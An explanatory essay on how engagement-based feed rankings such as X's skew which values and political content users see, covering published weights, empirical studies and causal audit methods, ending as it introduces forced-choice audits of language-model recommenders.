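A leads B by 8 percentage points on likes and trails by 2 points on replies, so the order flips at a reply weight of 8 ÷ 2 = 4. An engineer who raises the weight from 2 to 10 may only want more conversation on the platform, but the change also moves posts that clash with this user's values above posts that fit them.

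The same arithmetic gives the weight that a ranking implicitly puts on a value:

implicit weight of a value = Σ (weight of each action × change in its probability when a post expresses the value)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, and posts about rules generally get likes 8 percentage points less often and replies 2 percentage points more often than posts about caring. The implicit weight of rules relative to caring is then −0.08 + 0.02 × the reply weight. With a reply weight of 2, the result is −0.04, which favors caring. With a reply weight of 10, it is +0.12, which favors rules.

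According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code that X released in August 2026 weights replies ten times as heavily as likes, partly because rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. The formula uses only predictions about the person whose feed it is, so this doesn't make one actual reply worth ten actual likes.

### Different causes, same feed

Now suppose the reply weight is 2, but a more argumentative user has a 7% chance of replying to post B. B then scores 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.16 and beats A's 0.12. An auditor who sees B above A can't tell whether the platform weights replies heavily or the user replies a lot. With the other probabilities unchanged, B comes first whenever:

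reply weight × (chance of replying to B − 0.01) > 0.08

This condition depends only on the product of weight and behaviour. If X halved the reply weight while every user became twice as likely to reply to every post, all the scores would stay the same. This is the identification problem again, and recording more feeds would not solve it.

B can also come first because of a prediction error, such as the system predicting a 7% chance that the user will reply when the true chance is 3%, or because the accounts she follows posted nothing like A that day.

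B's lead depends on both the platform's reply weight and the user's replies. A would come first if the weight were zero or if the user never replied to posts like B. To restore the order each user would presumably prefer, the platform would have to set the weight below 4 for the first user and below about 1.3 for the argumentative one.

An auditor could tell the two explanations apart with other data, such as the platform's published weights or a record of how often the user replies.

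### Which values X amplified

Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 to measure how engagement-based ranking handled real posts from followed accounts. They labelled the values in each post with a language model and used a regression to estimate how those values related to the post's chance of reaching the For You feed.

| | Amplified | Demoted |
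|---|---|---|
| Groups of values | conservation (0.133), openness to change (0.034) | self-transcendence (−0.054), self-enhancement (−0.036) |
| Single values | rule conformity (0.023), societal security (0.021), tradition (0.017) | caring (−0.012), dependability (−0.009), universal concern (−0.006), preservation of nature (−0.003) |

A positive coefficient means that posts expressing the value more strongly were more likely to reach the For You feed. The coefficients for groups aren't comparable with those for single values.

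The researchers estimated the coefficients for single values after compressing the 19 labels into four combined measures, which kept 90% of the variation. Values that often appear in the same posts get similar coefficients partly because of this method, so the amplification of rule conformity, societal security and tradition is closer to one finding than to three.

The researchers then compared these values with the participants' own. They ranked the 19 values by their importance to each participant and correlated that ranking with the values' ranking in posts from accounts the participant followed. The average correlation was 0.302, with no difference between the parties, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation with the values that the algorithm amplified was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132), so the algorithm tended slightly to amplify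 values that participants considered less important.

| Each person's own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in the replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values people thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

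The preregistered replication again found a significant gap between the parties. But the Republican figure changed sign, so the safest reading is that amplification conflicted with Democrats' values and was roughly neutral for Republicans. Participants in both parties overestimated how well the algorithm suited them.

Even when amplification correlates negatively with a user's values, her feed as a whole may still fit them, because the mix of posts was fairly well matched before ranking. If 20% of the posts from accounts she follows are about caring and ranking cuts this to 18%, caring may still be the most common value she sees.

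The calculation also seems to apply the same amplification coefficient for each value to many users. If so, the correlation of −0.150 doesn't mean that X's system learned to show each user what she dislikes. Demoting caring for all users would produce a negative correlation for everyone who ranks caring near the top of her list, and a more negative one for the party whose members do so more often.

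### Do replies explain the mismatch?

Replies in the table matched people's values much less than likes and reposts did, which suggests an explanation. Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a Democrat replies to a post she objects to, the system learns that she replies to such posts and shows her more, and she replies to those too.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but the researchers cite code from 2023 that weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. As a rough estimate, if all the other engagement had been likes and the system's predictions matched how often people really acted, replies at the full weight of 27 would contribute about 184 points (27 × 6.8) for every 93.2 from likes. Replies would then account for about two thirds of the average score.

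But the evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers recorded engagement for 24 hours after collecting the feeds and got 961 labelled actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65 actions, split between two parties. The weight of 27 also predates the feeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted after the 2023 release that platforms change such weights frequently, and that Twitter had already updated the published file once.

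Another possible explanation is that the system gives weight to a post's general popularity. The posts that got the most likes, reposts and replies from X users overall matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so this weighting would show Democrats values they don't share even if they never replied to anything. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the partisan gap could come from a larger supply of right-wing content on X or from Democrats engaging more with posts they disagree with.

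The study was observational, and its main regression used only the values and the user as predictors. In the weeks before a presidential election, posts about crime and the border would have expressed rule conformity and societal security, but they may have spread because of their topic or their authors rather than those values.

The paper says future research must test the mechanism causally. Some of the researchers went further in an article for a general audience, republished by Stuff, where they called the heavy weighting of replies "the smoking gun". The paper's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

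X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave some support to the reply explanation on 18 August 2026, the day after the study appeared. Bier wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor" and that X had known about it, but said the algorithm no longer favoured replies in this way. According to Bier, X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts a month earlier, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier was in a position to know, but didn't explain in the post how X had measured ragebait.

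The boost appears smaller in the published code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X adds 15 to a base reply weight of 5, quadrupling it, but only for original posts by people who follow the user and are followed back. In the worked example, the same fourfold increase would raise the reply weight from 10 to 40. If A's author is a mutual follow and B's is not, A now ranks first, by 0.50 to 0.32. If neither is, B still ranks first. If B's author is the mutual follow instead, B scores 1.22. The boost gives mutual follows an advantage, but angry replies still count in a post's favour.

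X may since have addressed this more directly. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* describes a later release that labels posts that push people to reply. According to X, predicted replies don't count towards a labelled post's score. Without its reply points, post B would score 0.02 and rank below A at any reply weight. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active, because one of the switches that control it isn't public.

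### Impulses and considered preferences

Even an auditor who knew every weight and every user's reply rate would not know whether people want the posts they react to. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a gap between the behavior designers train a recommender to predict, such as clicks, and the preferences they hope to learn from it.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the gap between what people choose and what they want. Its example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest would rather have it moved out of reach. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

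In the model, a user has two decision-makers, one impulsive and one deliberate. The impulsive one reacts only to the current item. With probability *p*, the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberate one decides whether to stay. It gets an average benefit *v* from each item but gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items bring no benefit, but the user can leave only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive one.

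A session therefore has two parts, one that the user wants and one that she doesn't:

expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the wanted part, and the second covers the overrun, when each item reduces her benefit by *W* and gives her nothing in return. If the expected benefit is negative, the considered self doesn't open the app.

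Suppose each item is worth 2 and the user's time is worth 1 per item.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 4/5 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to put down as she will tolerate | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but one user gets nothing from her ten items and the other gets the largest benefit in the table. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two users apart. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, engagement will rise steadily until *p* passes 5/6, when the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some of the heaviest users announce they are deleting their accounts.

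Making content more tempting isn't always harmful, since items that appeal to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. In that case, engagement and benefit to users rise together at first, then diverge. The platform in the model aims to make its users better off, and goes wrong only because it treats their behavior as a measure of what they want.

Kleinberg and colleagues have to assume which of the two selves counts, and they treat the considered self's preferences as the person's true ones. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos needs no justification could dispute that choice, but some evidence favours it. In the experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people whose recommendations followed what they actually wanted, rather than what they ideally wanted, enjoyed the content more but felt less well off afterwards and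 were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The objections to political tweets in the audit by Milli and colleagues point the same way.

### Does hasty behaviour train more biased rankings?

If impulses distort what an algorithm learns, a ranking trained on hasty choices should be further from people's considered preferences than one trained on careful choices. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this with one bias, the tendency to favour one's own group.

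The researchers asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. As in the résumé studies, they randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. They also varied how much time participants had. One group had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds and a warning that this wasn't long. The others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

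Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film when the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same people, whose choices were not in either training set. The first algorithm ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than other recommendations, and the second ranked them about 1 position higher.

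The theory predicts this pattern, but the first step is less certain than it looks. Judging by the reported significance levels, the difference between 3.1 and 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. A second experiment with 753 white men found no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly lower for the rushed group (0.5 points against 0.8). Yet the algorithm trained on the rushed choices favoured the men's own group by 3.3 positions, compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on the unrushed choices.

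Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm can show a bias too small to detect in people's individual choices. It predicts from a few features, such as genre and the recommender's race, and averages out everything else that influenced each choice. A small, consistent preference then makes up a larger share of what remains, and sorting by the prediction can turn a small difference in probability into a difference of several places in the list. This explains the size of the algorithms' bias, but not why data from rushed participants produced more bias even though those participants had shown no more favouritism than the others.

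The researchers also audited two Facebook algorithms. The News Feed learns from quick reactions to friends' posts, while People You May Know, which suggests new friends, learns from decisions that users said they made more carefully. Interviewers watched 662 American users' screens over Zoom and recorded the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each author. They also asked the users how much they wanted to see each post from a person. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, the News Feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher. The team checked friend suggestions with 436 of the users and detected no such difference.

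In India, the team compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users and found a News Feed gap of 1.11 positions. Friend suggestions again showed no clear gap, though the smaller sample makes that result less precise.

The two Facebook algorithms differ in more than how carefully people use them. The News Feed ranks posts from people the user already knows, and she may have more contact with friends of her own race for reasons that a rating of a single post doesn't capture. The researchers did check that family members weren't producing the result. The controls for preferences also differed, because users rated how much they wanted to see a post but only how familiar a suggested friend was. Agan and colleagues call the comparison suggestive and rely on the laboratory experiment to isolate the effect of haste.

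Haste also doesn't explain the data from X very well. Writing a reply takes more thought than liking a post, and Agan and colleagues class commenting as one of the less automatic behaviours. On their theory, replies should match people's considered values better than likes do, but Epstein and colleagues found the opposite. A user may think carefully about a reply because she rejects the post. Behaviour can therefore mislead a ranking system when people act without thinking, but also when they respond thoughtfully to something they oppose. Slowing users down would help only with the first problem.

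### Creators adapt to the ranking

So far we have assumed that people would write the same posts whatever the ranking rewarded. But if posts like B reach more readers than posts like A, some people will write more posts like B. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) recounts that in 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned that an update to Facebook's feed had begun to boost junk and divisive content.

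That paper models creators who compete for limited attention by making whatever the algorithm ranks highly. They keep adjusting until none could gain exposure by being the only one to change their content, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The content they make at that point shows what the algorithm rewards, so the researchers propose calculating it before a platform launches a system, as a kind of audit. In the model, the result depends on technical choices such as exploration, which is how often the system shows items other than its best guesses. More exploration encourages broadly appealing content, and less encourages creators to specialise. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya and Vangala, 2024) also finds specialisation, with each producer concentrating on a single content feature.

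When creators adapt to a ranking, they can even undermine the platform's own goal. In the model in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), creators can put effort into quality or into tricks that attract engagement. Ranking a fixed set of posts by engagement produces the most engagement by definition, but once creators respond, it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a related failure that doesn't involve engagement. If a platform shows people everything on their favourite subjects regardless of quality, creators have no reason to make an effort, and quality collapses. A minimum quality standard partly restores the incentive, but capable creators then do just enough to meet it.

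These are theoretical results, and none of the models includes values such as caring or tradition. Evidence about real creators comes mainly from what they say they believe. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which some creators thought that algorithms favour provocative content and adjusted what they made. Some also thought that toxic comments increase a post's visibility, which would give them a reason to leave hateful ones up. Creators respond to what they think the ranking rewards, so a mistaken or outdated belief can change the supply of posts as much as a correct one. If X really has stopped rewarding angry replies, for example, creators who haven't noticed may keep provoking them.

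The usual measure of amplification also becomes misleading when authors adapt to the ranking. Suppose complaints make up 10% of posts from followed accounts and ranking raises them to 20% of the feed, an amplification ratio of 2. Authors notice and write more complaints, until these make up 20% of the accounts' posts and 30% of the feed. The ratio has fallen to 1.5, although users see more complaints than before and the ranking caused the increase. An auditor who compares the ranked feed with the accounts' posts on a single day would attribute most of the complaints to what the accounts post.

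In 2024, the accounts that Epstein and colleagues studied still posted largely in line with their followers' values, so adaptation to ranking hadn't erased that match. But those accounts had been posting to a ranked timeline for years, and a chronological feed from that year can't show what they would have written without ranking.

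## Finding out what causes a skew

Different mixtures of the system's objective, users' behaviour and the supply of posts can produce the same feed. To separate these causes, researchers have to look inside the system or find a situation in which only one of them changes.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published code and weights | A suspected hand-written rule | What the trained model predicts for each user |
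| A change to one weight | That behaviour and supply alone produce the skew | Why users react to some posts as they do |
| Bots that replay real histories | That the recommender alone leads users to the content | How earlier recommendations shaped those histories |
| Random assignment to feeds | That users' existing differences explain the effect | Which part of the algorithm is responsible |
| Reranking one kind of post | That other changes to the feed explain the effect on readers | Why the platform ranks such posts as it does |
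| Replaying the system with parts switched off | That a given part made no difference | Why that part works as it does |

### What X has published

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. X's documentation for the code lists a search index that supplies about half of the posts, several services that find posts by strangers, a small model that makes a first selection, a larger model that ranks the posts selected, and filters that hide or demote posts. Twitter published the weights separately from the code because it adjusts them often, as Arvind Narayanan explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

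Messing (2023) reports in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that a like at first counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply 27 times as much as a retweet. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists revised weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A reply therefore went from counting 54 times as much as a like to 27 times as much. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined a later version of the repository and found 30 weights, all set to zero by default. Most could take any value from −10,000 to 10,000. With the defaults, no prediction would affect the ranking, so the values in use had to come from somewhere else.

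X released the code of a rebuilt system in January 2026, again without the weights. Outsiders could see that a block counts against a post but not by how much, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out. In May, X added a small pre-trained version of its ranking network. It released the working weights and the filtering code on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). An X executive quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* said that people could now run the ranker outside the company.

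According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August release gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20 and reporting a post −234. As with replies, the weight for reports applies only to a prediction about one viewer. If the system predicts a 0.1% chance that she will report a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about what it would gain from a 47% chance that she will like it. Some users mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5).

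The weights have continued to change. Between August and December, the penalty for marking a post "not interested" fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. Mick reports that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 to −55.72, but the weight of a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708.

The list of actions changes too. The 2023 formula apparently ignored how long a user would pause on a post. Narayanan welcomed this because people stare at things they would never choose to share. By August 2026, each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 points. In October, Elon Musk said X was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

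Code is most useful for checking claims about deliberate rules. After the 2023 release, some readers thought they had found a rule that demoted tweets about Ukraine. Messing showed that the rule belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product, and did not affect ordinary tweets. The code did confirm that another rule doubled the scores of paying subscribers' tweets for people who didn't follow them and quadrupled the scores for people who did.

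Messing also describes code that tracked how tweets by Musk, prominent Democrats and prominent Republicans performed, and passed the results to the system Twitter used to test changes. Twitter removed this code after outsiders noticed it. If managers reject changes that lower a particular group's figures, they can influence what the feed favours without adding anything to the ranking formula.

### Why the weights don't determine the feed

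Even a complete list of weights isn't enough to show which posts a ranking favours, because the ranking also depends on the predictions that the weights multiply. In the earlier comparison of rules and caring, with a reply weight of 10, posts about rules lost 0.08 on likes but gained 0.20 on replies, so the ranking favoured rules. If X retrains its network on a quieter month and the predicted difference in replies shrinks from 2 percentage points to half a point, the gain falls to 0.05 and the ranking favours caring, even though the weights are the same.

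Narayanan argues that the training data matter much more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. Twitter withheld its trained models and the data in 2023 to protect users' privacy, so researchers who want to experiment with the formula have to build substitutes for them. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes a simulation with 50,000 users in which only the scoring rule varies, so any difference between runs comes from that rule. Its ranker uses Twitter's published weights for likes, retweets and replies, but the researchers trained it themselves on 18 features and had to choose a weight for quotes. The scoring rule could have a different effect on X.

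X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. In the August code, posts by strangers keep 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts by followed accounts. An author's second post keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. In the earlier example, a reply weight of 10 gave a post that fits the user's values 0.20 and one that clashes with them 0.32. If the clashing post comes from a stranger who already has a higher-scoring post in the feed, its score drops to 0.32 × 0.75 × 0.625 = 0.15, and the post that fits the user's values ranks above it.

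X then rearranges the top posts for variety, and the code that places advertisements can reorder them again to keep advertisements away from unsuitable posts. Separate rules decide whether a post can appear at all, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow have to pass 26 extra checks. If one of these checks often wrongly flags angry posts as spam, the feed could look calm even though the weights favour anger. Huszár and colleagues noted that Twitter's ranking in 2020 likewise depended on heuristics and other models as well as engagement predictions.

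Coding faults can also cause a skew. MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 X fixed a fault that may have filled the main feed with posts from accounts that users didn't follow. An auditor who collected feeds that month could have mistaken the fault for a priority. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published, although Messing saw no sign in 2023 that the released parts were inauthentic.

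### What happens when a weight changes

Changing a ranking weight shows more than reading it. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) describes the best-known example, using internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry face in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall.

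Facebook's users and the posts available to them presumably changed little at first, so the result is evidence that the weight on angry reactions had contributed to the skew. Users' behaviour contributed too, because the weight could only promote posts that people reacted to angrily. Users' activity did not change, which is evidence against the idea that Facebook needed to reward anger to keep them.

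X could test in the same way whether replies explain the mismatch between its feed and Democrats' values. It would set the reply weight to zero for a random group of users, change nothing else, and compare the values in the two groups' feeds. If the gap between the parties remained, replies would not be the main cause, at least in the short run. Outsiders can't run this experiment on X itself, but they could feed donated histories into the released ranker and score the same posts with and without the reply weight. This would miss how users and authors respond to the new order.

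### Bots that replay real histories

On YouTube, people who watch a lot of partisan videos also get partisan recommendations, so either could be causing the other. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*. They used real people's viewing histories, and for each person had several bots watch the same sequence of videos, so that YouTube would have the same information about each bot. One bot then continued with the videos that the person went on to watch. The others watched only recommended videos, chosen by fixed rules such as always picking from the sidebar or always picking from the homepage.

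The difference between the bots estimates what the person's own choices added:

effect of own choices = partisan share of what the person watched − partisan share of what a bot following recommendations watched

For example, if 50% of the person's later videos were partisan but 35% of the bot's were, the person's choices added 15 percentage points. On average, following only the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the real users' choices did. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos.

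In another experiment, bots with partisan viewing histories switched to moderate videos. After about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations no longer reflected any bot's partisan history, while the homepage recommendations changed more slowly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that viewing mostly reflected people's own preferences, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

The experiment is good evidence against the claim that YouTube was drawing these users towards more partisan videos than they would have chosen themselves. It is weaker evidence that the recommender had no part in their habits, since earlier recommendations may have introduced them to the channels they now seek out. The bots also chose videos by rule, and a bot that picks at random will usually miss the one angry video among twenty suggestions, while a real partisan may pick it every time. In that case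 the partisan viewing depends on both the person's taste and what the recommender offers, but the formula attributes all of the difference to the person.

### Randomly assigning people to feeds

An experimenter can find out how a feed affects its users by randomly assigning them to different feeds. Gauthier and colleagues did this on X without the company's help. They recruited American users through YouGov, asked which feed they normally used, and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

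Beforehand, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the chronological users and switching it off for the rest.

| Change, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
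| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. But the first column covers only the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and its account figure covers only 556 of them, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7 to 8.7 points for the first row and 0.8 to 10.2 for the second. A combined index of all the questions on policy and current events gives firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on picking a few answers out of many. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

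A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for the participants who agreed to install it.

| Share of posts | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm amplified conservative posts more than liberal ones, but these users still saw about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones in both feeds. The share of news fell the most, by more than half.

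Random assignment rules out the possibility that people with conservative opinions had simply preferred the algorithmic feed, but it doesn't show why that feed contained more conservative posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one, so a system that promotes posts with high engagement could have produced the skew without any political aim. The algorithmic feed both adds posts by strangers and reorders the rest, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

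### Why switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effect

If the algorithm's influence was only temporary, people who switched it off should have moved back about as far as the others had moved. The group that switched it off was three times larger, and a rough calculation from the published significance levels rules out falls of 4.7 and 5.5 points on the first two questions. A much smaller reversal is still possible.

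Gauthier and colleagues argue that this happens because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced to them. Participants who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists. By the end of the study, the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in those of participants who had never switched it on. Users who later turn the algorithm off will still see posts from the accounts they followed. This could also explain why a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes from switching to a chronological feed.

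The result supports Lum and Lazovich's objection that a chronological feed already contains the effects of past recommendations. Their simulation showed that this could happen, and the experiment found it among real users within seven weeks. An auditor who compares a long-standing user's chronological and algorithmic feeds will therefore tend to underestimate how much the algorithm has contributed to what the user sees.

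The explanation isn't certain, however, because the people in the two experiments had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who change the default setting may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as wanting more control. The experiment also didn't vary whom people followed, so it can't show that the new accounts changed their opinions.

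### What a feed prioritises and what it does to people

An audit of priorities asks what a feed shows more of. Whether seeing it changes people is a separate question, and each can have a different answer. A feed may double the share of cooking videos without affecting anyone's opinions, while a chronological feed full of insults has an amplification ratio of 1 and may still make its readers angrier. As a rough approximation:

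effect of ranking on readers = change in exposure × effect of each unit of exposure

Suppose ranking raises the number of hostile posts per hundred by five, and each extra hostile post per hundred makes readers feel 0.1 degrees colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The ranking then makes them 0.5 degrees colder. A content audit measures how many hostile posts the ranking adds, and an experiment that changes one kind of content measures the effect of each extra post. Multiplying the two assumes that the tenth hostile post has the same effect as the first, which may not be true.

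Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) measured an effect of exposure in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. Their browser extension intercepted X's algorithmic feed before it appeared on screen. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved these posts up or down. The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign and involved 1,256 participants. One trial reduced exposure to these posts and another increased it, each with a randomly assigned comparison group.

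People who saw fewer of these posts felt more than two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt more than two points colder. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on such feelings, but the two results are compatible. Gauthier and colleagues switched on the whole algorithm, which changed many things at once. It showed more entertainment and less news, and may have increased hostile posts only modestly. Piccardi and colleagues changed little except the hostile posts, so their result can't be explained by participants seeing more posts from strangers or fewer from news outlets.

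The direction and size of the reranking effect don't show whether X itself favours hostile posts, because participants would have reacted to the change even if X's ranking treated hostile and friendly posts alike. To identify X's priorities, an auditor still needs a comparison like the one by Milli and colleagues, who found that ranking made hostile political tweets more common. Multiplying that increase by Piccardi and colleagues' effect would be unreliable, because the two studies defined hostility differently and took place more than a year apart.

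### Tracing a selection to a stage

When a feed shows too few posts about caring, a platform's engineers can check where they disappeared. The overall amplification ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage:

overall ratio = (share retrieved ÷ share in inventory) × (share after filters ÷ share retrieved) × (share shown ÷ share after filters)

Suppose posts about caring make up 20% of the inventory, 16% of the posts the system retrieves, 16% of those that pass the filters and 12% of those it shows after ranking. Dividing each share by the one before it gives 0.8, 1.0 and 0.75, which multiply to an overall ratio of 0.6. Retrieval and ranking therefore reduce the share, while the filters leave it unchanged.

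This calculation locates the loss but doesn't prove what would happen if someone changed a stage. If two retrieval services find the same complaints, switching off either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies them. An engineer who tests the services one at a time would conclude that neither is responsible. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) therefore tests combinations. It counts a service as responsible for a result if switching it off changes the result, either on its own or after other services have been switched off without changing the result. A service is more responsible when fewer others have to be switched off first.

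Their main example is a film recommender with nine services, which they call routes. The system merges the routes' suggestions into a list of 200 films, and a ranking model then picks ten to display. For one user, *Mary Poppins* was not among the ten. One route had never suggested the film, and switching off that route alone made no difference. Switching off three other routes didn't bring the film in either, but switching off all four put it in sixth place. The first route had been supporting competing films that took up places in the list of 200.

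Li and colleagues replayed 258,809 cases of this kind, using data on films, beauty products and online retail. They found at least one responsible component in 4% to 16% of the cases, depending on the data and the system. At least 93% of the responsible components mattered only in combination with other changes. Testing components one at a time found 0.4% to 7.5% of the responsible ones.

It is debatable whether a component that matters only after three other changes is a cause in a useful sense. In the actual run, *Mary Poppins* reached the ranking model, which put it 15th, so many people would blame that model, which the study didn't examine as a possible cause. But engineers who want to fix a problem need to know which changes work only in combination, because a single change may have no effect when several parts do the same job.

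The researchers compared different ways of merging the routes' suggestions. Two methods gave different outcomes in only 0.3% to 2.4% of cases, but when the same item was missing under both, the sets of responsible routes differed by 21% to 54%. Two systems can therefore produce almost the same recommendations for different reasons, which limits what outsiders can infer from the recommendations.

Nine components that can each be on or off give 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations to replay, and 20 would give over a million, so a large platform could test only a selection. To explain a skew in values, its engineers would also have to replay many users' requests and compare the share of posts about caring each time, instead of following a single film. Researchers outside the company can't run such replays, but under the EU's Digital Services Act they could request logs of which posts passed each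 stage and at least calculate the stage ratios.

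## Putting forced choices to recommenders built on language models

Researchers outside X can't replay its recommender with one part switched off, but they can run a similar test when a language model does the selecting. AI search tools such as ChatGPT and Perplexity read a batch of web pages and cite a few of them, and shopping agents pick products for their users. An auditor can give the underlying model two articles that differ only in the outlet's name, record its choice and repeat the test thousands of times. Unlike editors in a conjoint experiment, who get tired and remember earlier questions, a model can start every trial from the same state.

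Researchers say that a model prefers a source if it picks that source more often when everything else is equal. The term describes the model's choices and implies nothing about wants or feelings.

### From choices to an exchange rate

The auditor first builds pairs of items whose features, such as outlet and date, vary independently. The model then gets each pair in both orders, because position alone can sway its choice, and in several wordings. Finally, the auditor fits a choice model to the results. A common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option a score β:

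chance of choosing A over B = exp(β<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (exp(β<sub>A</sub>) + exp(β<sub>B</sub>))

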